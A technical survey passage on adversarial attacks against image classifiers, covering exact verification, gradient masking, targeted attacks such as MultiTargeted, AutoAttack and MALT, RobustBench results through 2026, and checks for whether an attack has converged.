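In the worst case, the solver has to examine every combination. But if a ReLU's input cannot change sign within the perturbation bound, the ReLU is linear there and needs no variable. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues proved this for all but about 312 per image. In their largest network, for CIFAR-10, about 1,900 of 107,496 ReLUs remained, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. A network with 500 ReLUs was harder, because the inputs to about 298 of them might change sign.

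The large networks were trained with methods designed to make robustness provable. The undefended networks in the study had only 40 or 60 hidden neurons, so the results do not show that exact solvers can handle ordinary networks with 100,000 ReLUs.

The table compares PGD with the exact results for networks on which the solver settled every test image. The first four rows are networks of one design with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained for the bound in its row. The last row is an adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs. The final column, calculated from the others, gives the share of successful attacks that PGD missed, excluding images the network misclassified without an attack.

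| Bound ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error within the bound | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| 0.1 (400 ReLUs) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

PGD gave an error of 76.52% on the 107,496-ReLU network with a bound of 8 grey levels. The solver showed that the true error was between 77.29% and 77.60%.

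PGD thus estimated the error rate well when the bound was small, but missed a considerable share of the vulnerable images when it was large. Tjeng and colleagues found that it mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial version lay just inside the bound. A run succeeds only if descent from its starting point leads to a misclassified image, and they expected such starting points to be rarer when the nearest adversarial image is far away. They analyzed the misses using one random start per image, so more runs would presumably have found some of the missed adversarial images. They also warned that a developer could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that many of the nearest adversarial images lie just inside the bound.

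### A theorem about a single step

An exact solver can show that descent does well on a network, but not why. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave an explanation for one type of network, which computes the score

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

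and assigns one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. The input x has d entries and a length of √d. Each hidden neuron i, numbered from 1 to k, has a list of weights $w_i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The neuron applies a fixed function ψ to the weighted sum of the inputs. Its output then counts positively or negatively, depending on $a_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

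Their first theorem assumes that ψ is smooth: it is not constant, its slope has an upper limit, and so does the rate at which the slope changes. Let q be the acceptable probability of failure. There are constants C₁ to C₄, which depend only on ψ, such that if

$$k \ge C_1 \log^3(1/q) \quad \text{and} \quad d \ge C_2 \log(k/q)\log(1/q)$$

then, with a probability of at least 1 − q, the single step from x to x + η∇f(x) changes the class. Here η has the opposite sign to f(x) and a magnitude of C₃√log(1/q). The length of the step is at most C₄√log(1/q).

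This limit on the step's length doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, while the length of x grows as √d, so the change becomes smaller relative to the image as d increases. With 10,000 inputs, x has a length of 100 and the step has a length of about 1.

The proof combines three properties of these networks, each of which holds with high probability.

- The score is of the order of 1, however many neurons the network has. It is a sum of k terms with random signs, which largely cancel, divided by √k.
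- The gradient also has a length of the order of 1.
- The gradient changes slowly. Over a distance of 1, it changes by about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose the score is 0.7, the gradient has length 0.7 and d is 10,000. If f were linear, a step of length 1 against the gradient would bring the score to zero. Over that distance, the gradient changes by about 0.01, so the actual score is within about 0.01 of zero, and a slightly longer step changes the class.

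The function is nearly linear only over distances much shorter than √d. Farther away, it may have many maxima and minima. Descent works without convexity in these networks because the nearest misclassified input lies within the nearly linear region. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014.

A second theorem covers ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. It requires more neurons than input dimensions, with k at least C₁d log²(d), and it also requires d/log(d) to be at least C₂ log⁴(k) log(1/q). The proof replaces the limit on how fast the slope changes with the fact that few ReLUs switch on or off over a short distance. For ReLUs, the attacker doesn't need the gradient at the particular input, because a step along the sum of all $a_i w_i$, which is the same for every input, would also work.

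Daniely and Schacham had earlier proved that several steps of descent succeed on ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs. The new theorem left open the cases of networks with roughly as many neurons as inputs and networks with exponentially many neurons. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a one-step result for a wider range of activation functions ψ.

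Bubeck and colleagues tested their result on random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and neurons, a step along the gradient changed the class for all 10,000 combinations of network and input. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but only at larger sizes. The search allowed values of η up to 20, which for 50 inputs can produce a step longer than the input. But the average η needed stayed roughly constant as the networks grew, as the theorem predicts.

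Trained image classifiers meet only some of the assumptions. They have many inputs, and their width is not exponential in the number of inputs. But training makes their weights, which start as independent random numbers, depend on the data and on each other, and it pushes the scores of the training images away from zero. Most image classifiers also have more than two layers and more than two classes.

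Adversarial training shows that this matters. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, and it resisted those but not attacks that took several steps. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are still hard to explain theoretically. Their theorem is best read as explaining why networks are vulnerable before anyone has tried to make them robust.

### Flat regions in kernel classifiers

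A multi-step attack can stop before reaching a good solution. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) analyses a version of PGD with infinitely small steps. This version stops where the gradient is zero, or at the edge of the allowed region if the gradient points straight outward. A point with zero gradient may be a maximum or a *saddle point*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The paper proposes a small push near each saddle point, in the direction where the loss curves upward most strongly.

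Biggio and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that descent could stall in flat regions. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied this systematically. They attacked SVMs with a *radial basis function* kernel, which compute the score

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} + b$$

The $x_i$ are training examples, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, $\alpha_i$ is the example's weight and b is a constant. Each example influences the score only within a neighbourhood set by the kernel width, √(2/γ). With γ at 0.05, the exponential for an example at distance 5 is 0.29. With γ at 0.5, it is about 0.000004. If the kernel is narrow relative to the distance between the classes, the score is almost flat in the gap between them. Descent moves away from the examples of the original class, but then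 has almost no gradient to follow towards the other class.

Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs to distinguish pairs of digits and counted an attack as successful if it changed the class within 30 steps. The table gives their results for the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST.

| γ | Kernel width | Accuracy without attack | Success, 1 classified as 2 | Success, 2 classified as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
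| 0.05 | 6.3 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 4.0 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Changing a 1 into a 2 became much harder as the width fell from 4.5 to 4.0, although accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. For changing a 2 into a 1, the success rate fell at much larger widths. It also fell sharply for other pairs of digits and on a second set of handwritten digits, but at different widths. Attacks on linear SVMs always succeeded.

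Han and Rubinstein could roughly predict the falls without running an attack. They measured the distance from each example that defines the boundary to the nearest such example of the other class. Attacks tended to fail when few of these distances were within 2/√γ. But at γ = 0.025, only 54.8% of the attacks on the digit 2 succeeded, even though all of its distances were within this limit.

The limit of 30 steps lowers all these rates. Han and Rubinstein acknowledged that more steps would raise them, but thought a person checking the images would notice the resulting changes. Some of the failed attacks may therefore have been slow rather than trapped. In a two-dimensional illustration with a narrow kernel, they saw descent either move away from the boundary or take many more steps to reach it.

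For classifiers with more than two classes, they proposed a different objective. An SVM of this kind computes a score for each class, and plain descent lowers the score $f_1$ of the current class. Han and Rubinstein instead lowered the quotient of $f_1$ and the score $f_2$ of another class. For dodging, $f_2$ is the second-highest score, and for impersonation it is the target's score. The gradient of the quotient is

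$$\nabla\left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right) = \frac{1}{f_2}\left(\nabla f_1 - \frac{f_1}{f_2}\nabla f_2\right)$$

With scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the gradient of the lower score gets six times as much weight as that of the higher one. The difference between the scores, which Carlini and Wagner had found very effective on the logits of neural networks, weights the two gradients equally, so it can shrink while both scores fall. If the scores drop to 0.3 and 0.01, the difference improves from 0.5 to 0.29, but the quotient worsens from 6 to 30.

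On SVMs for all ten MNIST digits with γ at 0.5, plain descent succeeded on about 24% of images and the quotient on 100%. The total change averaged about 18 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to turning 18 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Misclassified images therefore existed nearby even when plain descent failed to find them, and its low success rate had made the SVMs look much more robust than they were.

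The quotient works less well if $f_2$ is negative, because raising $f_1$ then lowers the quotient too, and part of the step goes in the wrong direction. On the second set of digits, where $f_2$ was negative, the quotient succeeded 71.2% of the time and plain descent 38.2%. On another kind of network with radial basis functions, the rates were 74.1% for the quotient and 79.9% for plain descent. Impersonation mostly succeeded on MNIST, except when the target was 0, whose score was always negative. Han and Rubinstein doubled the success rate for that target by first turning the image into a 6.

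With two classes, the quotient is useless because one score is always minus the other, which keeps the quotient constant. The results in the table therefore do not show how many of those failures a better attack could have avoided.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier makes gradient descent fail but adversarial images still exist. Carlini and Wagner had found gradient masking in defensive distillation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how common it was among newer defences. The researchers circumvented seven of nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

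They used the term *obfuscated gradients* for the effect that makes standard gradient attacks fail on such defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three forms of it.

- *Shattered gradients* do not exist or are wrong, because the defence includes an operation without a usable slope or causes numerical errors. If a defence rounds every pixel to black or white, for example, almost no small change affects the output, so the gradient is zero. But a pixel just below the threshold still flips when it crosses it.
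- *Stochastic gradients* change from one computation to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. A step that helps against one random version may not help against the next.
- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, each time on the previous output. If every pass halves the gradient, 20 passes shrink it to about a millionth.

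An evaluator who runs an ordinary gradient attack on such a defence finds that the loss hardly rises and reports a high robust accuracy. Agreement between restarts does not show that this estimate is reliable. If the gradient is zero everywhere, each run stays where it began, and the final losses can be as similar as those Mądry and colleagues observed.

The researchers developed a separate attack technique for each form. The defences failed because adversarial images still existed within the bound and an attack adapted to the defence could find them.

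Adversarial training with PGD held up better. Carlini and colleagues, who describe it as among the strongest of the ICLR defences, used Reluplex to check whether it only made adversarial images harder for gradient descent to find. The solver finished on both the undefended and the adversarially trained MNIST network for 35 pairs of image and target class. Across these pairs, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial image from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances come from an exact solver, gradient masking cannot explain the increase. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

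## 2019 to 2026: testing dodging by aiming at many classes

An ordinary dodging attack may move an image towards a wrong class that it cannot reach within the perturbation bound. From 2019, evaluators reduced this risk by running separate attacks towards several wrong classes and counting the image as vulnerable if any of them changed its label.

### One run for each wrong class

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed *MultiTargeted*, a version of PGD that changes the target class from one restart to the next. In a run aimed at class t, the attack raises

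$$z_t - z_y$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class. If there are more restarts than wrong classes, each class gets several. An evaluator who cannot afford to try every class can keep only those with the highest logits.

MultiTargeted's loss compares the target's logit only with that of the true class, whereas Carlini and Wagner's impersonation loss compares it with the highest of all the other logits. With MultiTargeted, a third class may overtake both the target and the true class, but the dodging attack still succeeds because the network misclassifies the image.

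Gowal and colleagues illustrated the advantage with a one-pixel linear classifier that traps dodgers like the earlier example with scores of 1, 3x and −2x. With two random starts, a dodger who uses the margin loss succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds in two runs. In a second example, where fewer starting points lead to the right end of the allowed range, the margin loss succeeds only 25% of the time.

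Such traps are less common in random linear classifiers. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment a million times with random weights and three classes. Ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where success was possible, and in 92.39% of those where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. In tests with more classes, it succeeded less often when fewer classes were reachable. Good classifiers tend to leave few reachable classes, so the problem is likely to be greatest on the networks evaluators most want to test.

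They also proved that if a network is linear within a convex allowed region, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack.

Real networks are only approximately linear, so Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with MultiTargeted on CIFAR-10, giving each attack 180,000 gradient steps per image. Ordinary PGD made 180 runs of 1,000 steps, while MultiTargeted made 20 such runs for each of the nine wrong classes. A network from Mądry and colleagues had a measured accuracy of 44.51% under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%.

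These differences are small, about 46 and 63 of the 10,000 test images, but more restarts did not remove them. Ordinary PGD stopped improving, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class did better than hundreds of ordinary runs. Ordinary PGD also had an advantage in the comparison, because Gowal and colleagues tuned it for each model but left MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

On an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD did slightly better than aiming at many classes with the same amount of computation, reducing accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.43%. This network's logits are far from linear near the test images, so a run towards the right target class can still end in a poor local maximum. Gowal and colleagues concluded that the number of restarts matters more for this network than the choice of loss.

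The choice of attack can also affect which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a network with additional denoising layers and a similar one without them appeared to differ in robustness when tested with ordinary PGD, but were about equally robust when tested with MultiTargeted.

### A step size that depends on the budget

Croce and Hein included targeted runs in *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that an evaluator can use without tuning. They traced many overestimates of robustness to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and replaced both.

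Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, takes the number of iterations as its only setting. The first step has a size of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one limit to the other. The attack then checks its progress at fixed fractions of the budget. With 100 iterations, the checks come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

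- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the previous check, and the attack did not halve the step size at that check.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image it has found. Each update combines three quarters of the new gradient move with one quarter of the previous move.

With 1,000 iterations, the first check comes after 220 steps, so the attack explores with long steps for ten times as long as with 100 iterations. The loss rises more slowly than with fewer iterations but ends higher. Ordinary PGD does not adapt its step size to the number of iterations.

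Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for robustness under an L-infinity bound. With cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six did on 32 networks. Most of the other 11 had gradient masking, and on those PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

When the logits are very large, the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. The size of the margin loss also depends on their scale, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could cause numerical errors there too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which does not depend on the scale:

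$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is the true one. The loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would leave this loss unchanged, but cross-entropy would drop from 0.17 to practically zero. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classification is correct, and becomes positive once another class has the highest logit.

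The denominator also affects which way the attack moves. Logits of 4, 3 and 3 give a loss of −1, while 4, 3 and 0 give −0.25, although the second-highest logit is 1 below the highest in both cases. Croce and Hein wanted the loss to favour a single strong rival class because this favours a change of label. But the loss can therefore rise while the gap between the top two logits stays the same.

Across the 43 networks, the average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The best version of ordinary PGD left 54.84% with cross-entropy, so changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than the new step size did. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

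For a run aimed at class t, Croce and Hein changed both parts of the ratio:

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would always be −1 when the true class ranked first and the target third, so the gradient would be zero. With logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the new formula gives −3/3.5, or about −0.86. The attack can raise this value by bringing the target's logit closer to the true class's logit.

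### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines the two forms of APGD with two existing attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run.
- APGD with targeted DLR makes one run towards each of nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also makes one run towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random trials, using the network's scores but not its gradients.

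Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. AutoAttack counts an image as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds within the bound. The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These nine are all of the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted runs and chose targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted DLR reduced classifiers' accuracy more than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 cases. The untargeted attack had five restarts and the targeted one had nine runs, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computation. The extra computation is unlikely to explain the largest gap, 12.48 percentage points, because Gowal and colleagues gained little from further restarts.

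Targets also reduce the computation FAB needs. Its untargeted form computes a gradient for every class in every iteration, which takes too long with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted form uses only the boundary between the true class and the target.

### How far the claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For 48 of the networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

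The table shows six of the results. "Claimed" is the accuracy under attack that the original paper reported, and the next three columns give the accuracy under single components or variants of AutoAttack.

| Defence and images | Claimed | Untargeted cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | DLR with nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
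| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 31.27% | 32.34% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% | 88.50% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 33.38% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

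Adversarial interpolation training was much more robust than the network from Mądry and colleagues according to its developers' figures, but less robust under AutoAttack. An attack using only cross-entropy left its accuracy at 71.40%, so an evaluator who relied on that attack alone would not have noticed the weakness.

The k-winners-take-all network shows why AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB failed on every correctly classified image. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on most of the MNIST networks. Targeted DLR was usually the strongest on the other datasets. Its largest shortfall from the best attack was also the smallest of the four, at no more than 12 percentage points, compared with 89 for untargeted cross-entropy.

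### Choosing targets by estimated distance

AutoAttack chooses its nine targets by the network's confidence in them, but a class with a high logit may still be hard to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, ranked the classes by an estimate of their distance:

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t\|}$$

DeepFool uses this ratio to find the nearest boundary. The ratio can favour a class whose logit is far below that of the predicted class. On one ImageNet image, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit, which AutoAttack would never try.

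DeepFool recomputes the ratio at every step, whereas MALT computes it once, on the original image, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT then runs APGD with targeted DLR towards the nine closest of these classes, one at a time, until a run succeeds.

The ratio estimates the L2 distance, but Melamed and colleagues tested the attack under L-infinity bounds. The exact L-infinity distance in a linear classifier would have the sum of the absolute gradient differences as its denominator, so the ranking is approximate even where the network is linear.

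It also depends on the gradients staying similar between the original image and the adversarial one. Melamed and colleagues proved that they do in two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, when the image moves at right angles to that subspace. The proof requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls to zero, which excludes ReLUs. In tests on trained image classifiers, the logits roughly followed a linear prediction along the path of a successful attack. The prediction was less accurate for an image on which AutoAttack had failed and MALT had succeeded by aiming at the class in 52nd place.

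Each of nine networks near the top of a robustness leaderboard had almost the same accuracy under MALT as under AutoAttack. For each network, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus one to three more of the 5,000 ImageNet images or up to seven more of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images.

The gain in speed was much larger. MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each attack needs when every run on an image fails.

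| Component | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the classes | none | 100 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 200 | none |
| Targeted DLR, nine classes | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine classes | 2,727 | none |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | none |
| Total | 9,727 | 1,900 |

Most of the saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack. Omitting them did not make the attack less successful on the nine networks. But an evaluator who relied on MALT alone could seriously overestimate the robustness of a defence such as k-winners-take-all, against which Square Attack did much better than any gradient attack.

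### The cost of many classes

At 100 iterations per run, each target class takes 200 passes through the network. For an image that resists every run, trying all the wrong classes takes 1,800 passes on CIFAR-10, 19,800 on CIFAR-100 and 199,800 on ImageNet. Evaluators of networks with many classes therefore have to select targets, and they can miss the only class that would have worked.

Ranking by distance reduces the computation needed to choose good target classes, but improving the choice further seems to gain little. When Melamed and colleagues computed the ratio for all of ImageNet's classes instead of only the top 100, the accuracy of the network they tested stayed at 59.84%. On CIFAR-10, where nine targets cover every wrong class, a better ranking can only make the attack succeed sooner.

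### When ordinary dodging is enough

Any misclassified image within the bound proves that the network is vulnerable there, however the attacker found it. Targeted runs matter only for images that survive an untargeted attack. If nearly none do, as with some weak defences, the untargeted attack is enough to disprove the defence's reported accuracy. One defence that Croce and Hein tested had a reported accuracy of 32.32%, which a single untargeted run with cross-entropy disproved by reducing it to 8.16%. AutoAttack reduced it further, to 0.28%.

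Croce and Hein also used untargeted losses for nine tests of defences with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at every step to reduce the effect of the randomness, and repeating this for nine target classes would have multiplied an already large amount of computation. Untargeted cross-entropy was the strongest single attack, but they did not compare it with targeted runs on these defences. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than claimed in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

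Evaluators can also strengthen ordinary dodging attacks without choosing target classes. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between cross-entropy and either the margin loss or DLR within one run lowered the measured accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average.

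### The leaderboards in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still used AutoAttack as its standard test in April 2026. An early version of its front page labelled the task "untargeted", although 18 of AutoAttack's 19 gradient-based runs aim at a particular class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a defence paper, describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboards list 98 robust models for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

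Developers may design defences to suit a fixed test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invited evaluations with attacks adapted to particular defences. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy from any accepted evaluation next to the AutoAttack result and ranks models by that lowest accuracy. The table gives some entries from April 2026, all for a bound of 8 grey levels or very slightly less.

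| Images and defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 73.71% | 73.71% | none |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, second place | 75.28% | 73.10% | attack adapted to the defence |
| CIFAR-10, neural differential equation, 16th place | 71.28% | 64.20% | transfer from another network |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all, 94th place | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD |
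| CIFAR-100, first place | 42.67% | 42.66% | MALT |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse, second place | 44.78% | 42.25% | attack adapted to the defence |

The network in first place on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack. An undefended network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.78% correctly without an attack and 0% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists the same networks in first place on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses only a quarter of the test images to save computation, and reports accuracies about 0.5 percentage points above the leaderboard's.

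A better choice of targets now makes very little difference to these figures. Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered 11 of the CIFAR-10 entries by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. MALT lowered two CIFAR-100 entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points. Attacks suited to a particular defence had much larger effects. *MeanSparse* (2024) added an operation to networks that others had already trained, and claimed records on both datasets. When evaluators used a substitute gradient for that operation, the modified networks fell below the current leaders.

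*MeanSparse* also claimed to raise accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%. In the same year, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported an L-infinity accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

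## 2019 to 2026: how many iterations are enough

AutoAttack stops each gradient run after 100 iterations. Gowal and colleagues used 1,000 per run, and Carlini and Wagner used up to 10,000 for each value of their constant c. An evaluator who stops too early overestimates a model's robustness. Stopping early can weaken the attack even more when an attacker computes images on a surrogate model and wants another model to assign them to a chosen class.

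### Three stopping rules

An attack can stop at the first success, as MALT does. This is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether a misclassified image exists within a fixed bound. Stopping this early is a poor choice for transfer, because an image that has only just crossed one model's class boundary may not have crossed another's.

An attack can also stop when the objective has almost stopped changing, as in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 work. This adapts the number of steps to each image, but a flat region of the objective can end the run before the attack has made any progress.

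Many researchers instead fix the number of iterations in advance, which makes it easier to compare attacks or models with similar amounts of computation. A fixed number also suits graphics processors, which compute gradients for a whole batch of images together. *AttackBench* uses batches of 128 for CIFAR-10. If 127 images succeed after ten steps and the last one needs 1,000, the software must either remove the finished images or keep computing gradients for them.

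Adversarial training runs the attack each time the network trains on an image. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, so each image required seven gradients for the attack and an eighth to update the weights. With 100 steps, training would take nearly 13 times as long.

Limiting the number of iterations keeps an attack feasible when each one is slow. Each iteration of the physical attack by Sharif and colleagues took almost a minute, so they stopped after 300. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) also used 300 iterations in *On Success and Simplicity*, but they did so because they wanted models other than the surrogate to assign the image to the target class, and success on those models rose slowly.

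| Attack | Goal | Loss | Iterations | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 2014 | dodging | cross-entropy | 1 | fast enough for adversarial training |
| DeepFool, 2015 | dodging | logit gap to the nearest class | usually fewer than 3 | stops when the label changes |
| Basic iterative method, 2016 | dodging | cross-entropy | 10 for a bound of 8, 20 for a bound of 16 | enough to reach the edge of the allowed region |
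| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | both | cross-entropy | 300 | diminishing returns |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | impersonation | margin loss | 10,000 for each c | smallest possible change |
| PGD in adversarial training, 2017 | dodging | cross-entropy | 7 | runs throughout training |
| MultiTargeted, 2019 | dodging, by aiming at each class | target's logit minus true class's | 1,000 per run, 180 runs | same total as the attack it was tested against |
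| AutoAttack, 2020 | dodging, mostly by aiming at nine classes | mainly cross-entropy and DLR | 100 per gradient run | one standard test for all models |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2020 | impersonation on other models | target's logit | 300 | slow rise of transfer |

These numbers depend on the step size and the bound, and an iteration can take far more computation in one attack than in another. An evaluator therefore needs a way to check whether a given number of iterations was enough.

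### Checking for convergence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who test defences to plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations for at least a few images. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. The paper also suggests doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same.

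As a rough guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations when the bound is 8 grey levels and the step size is 1. The number of iterations needed generally grows in proportion to the bound and falls as the step size increases. With a step size of 1, a pixel can move from its lower limit to its upper limit in 16 steps, but with a step size of 0.1 it needs 160. The paper also cites a case in which an attack needed a million iterations.

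An evaluator has little reason to limit an attack to a few iterations. Carlini and colleagues point out that it is hard to think of a realistic attacker who can compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

The doubling test can give false reassurance, because extra steps change nothing if a defence makes the gradient zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend several other checks:

- An attack with no bound should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class.
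- Under an L-infinity bound of half the pixel range, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey.
- A larger bound should raise the success rate, and an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- At least once, the evaluator should start the attack from random points near the image, preferably ten or more, and compare the results.

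They warn that a defence can pass every check on their list and still be ineffective.

For the doubling test, the evaluator has to run an attack such as APGD again from the start rather than extend the finished run. APGD adjusts its step sizes to the total number of iterations, so 100 iterations followed by another 100 are not the same as a run of 200.

### Signs of an unfinished attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers mostly neglected this advice. It cites 13 later defences whose robustness the developers had again overestimated. Two earlier evaluations had stopped PGD after only 7 and 10 steps.

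Pintor and colleagues turned common failures into six automatic checks. One of them detects an attack that was still improving when it stopped. Let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss that the attack has found by step i. After n steps, the check computes

$$D = \frac{\hat L^{(n-k)} - \hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

D is the share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last k steps. Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and treated a run as unfinished if D was 1% or more. For example, if the loss starts at 5, is 1.1 with ten steps left and ends at 1, D is 0.1/4, or 2.5%, so the attack needs more steps.

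The other five checks look for these problems:

- The gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it.
- The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, between the image and random points very close to it, which suggests that the gradient is too noisy to follow.
- The last image in the run fails although an earlier one succeeded.
- The image fools the surrogate but not the defended model.
- An attack with no bound fails.

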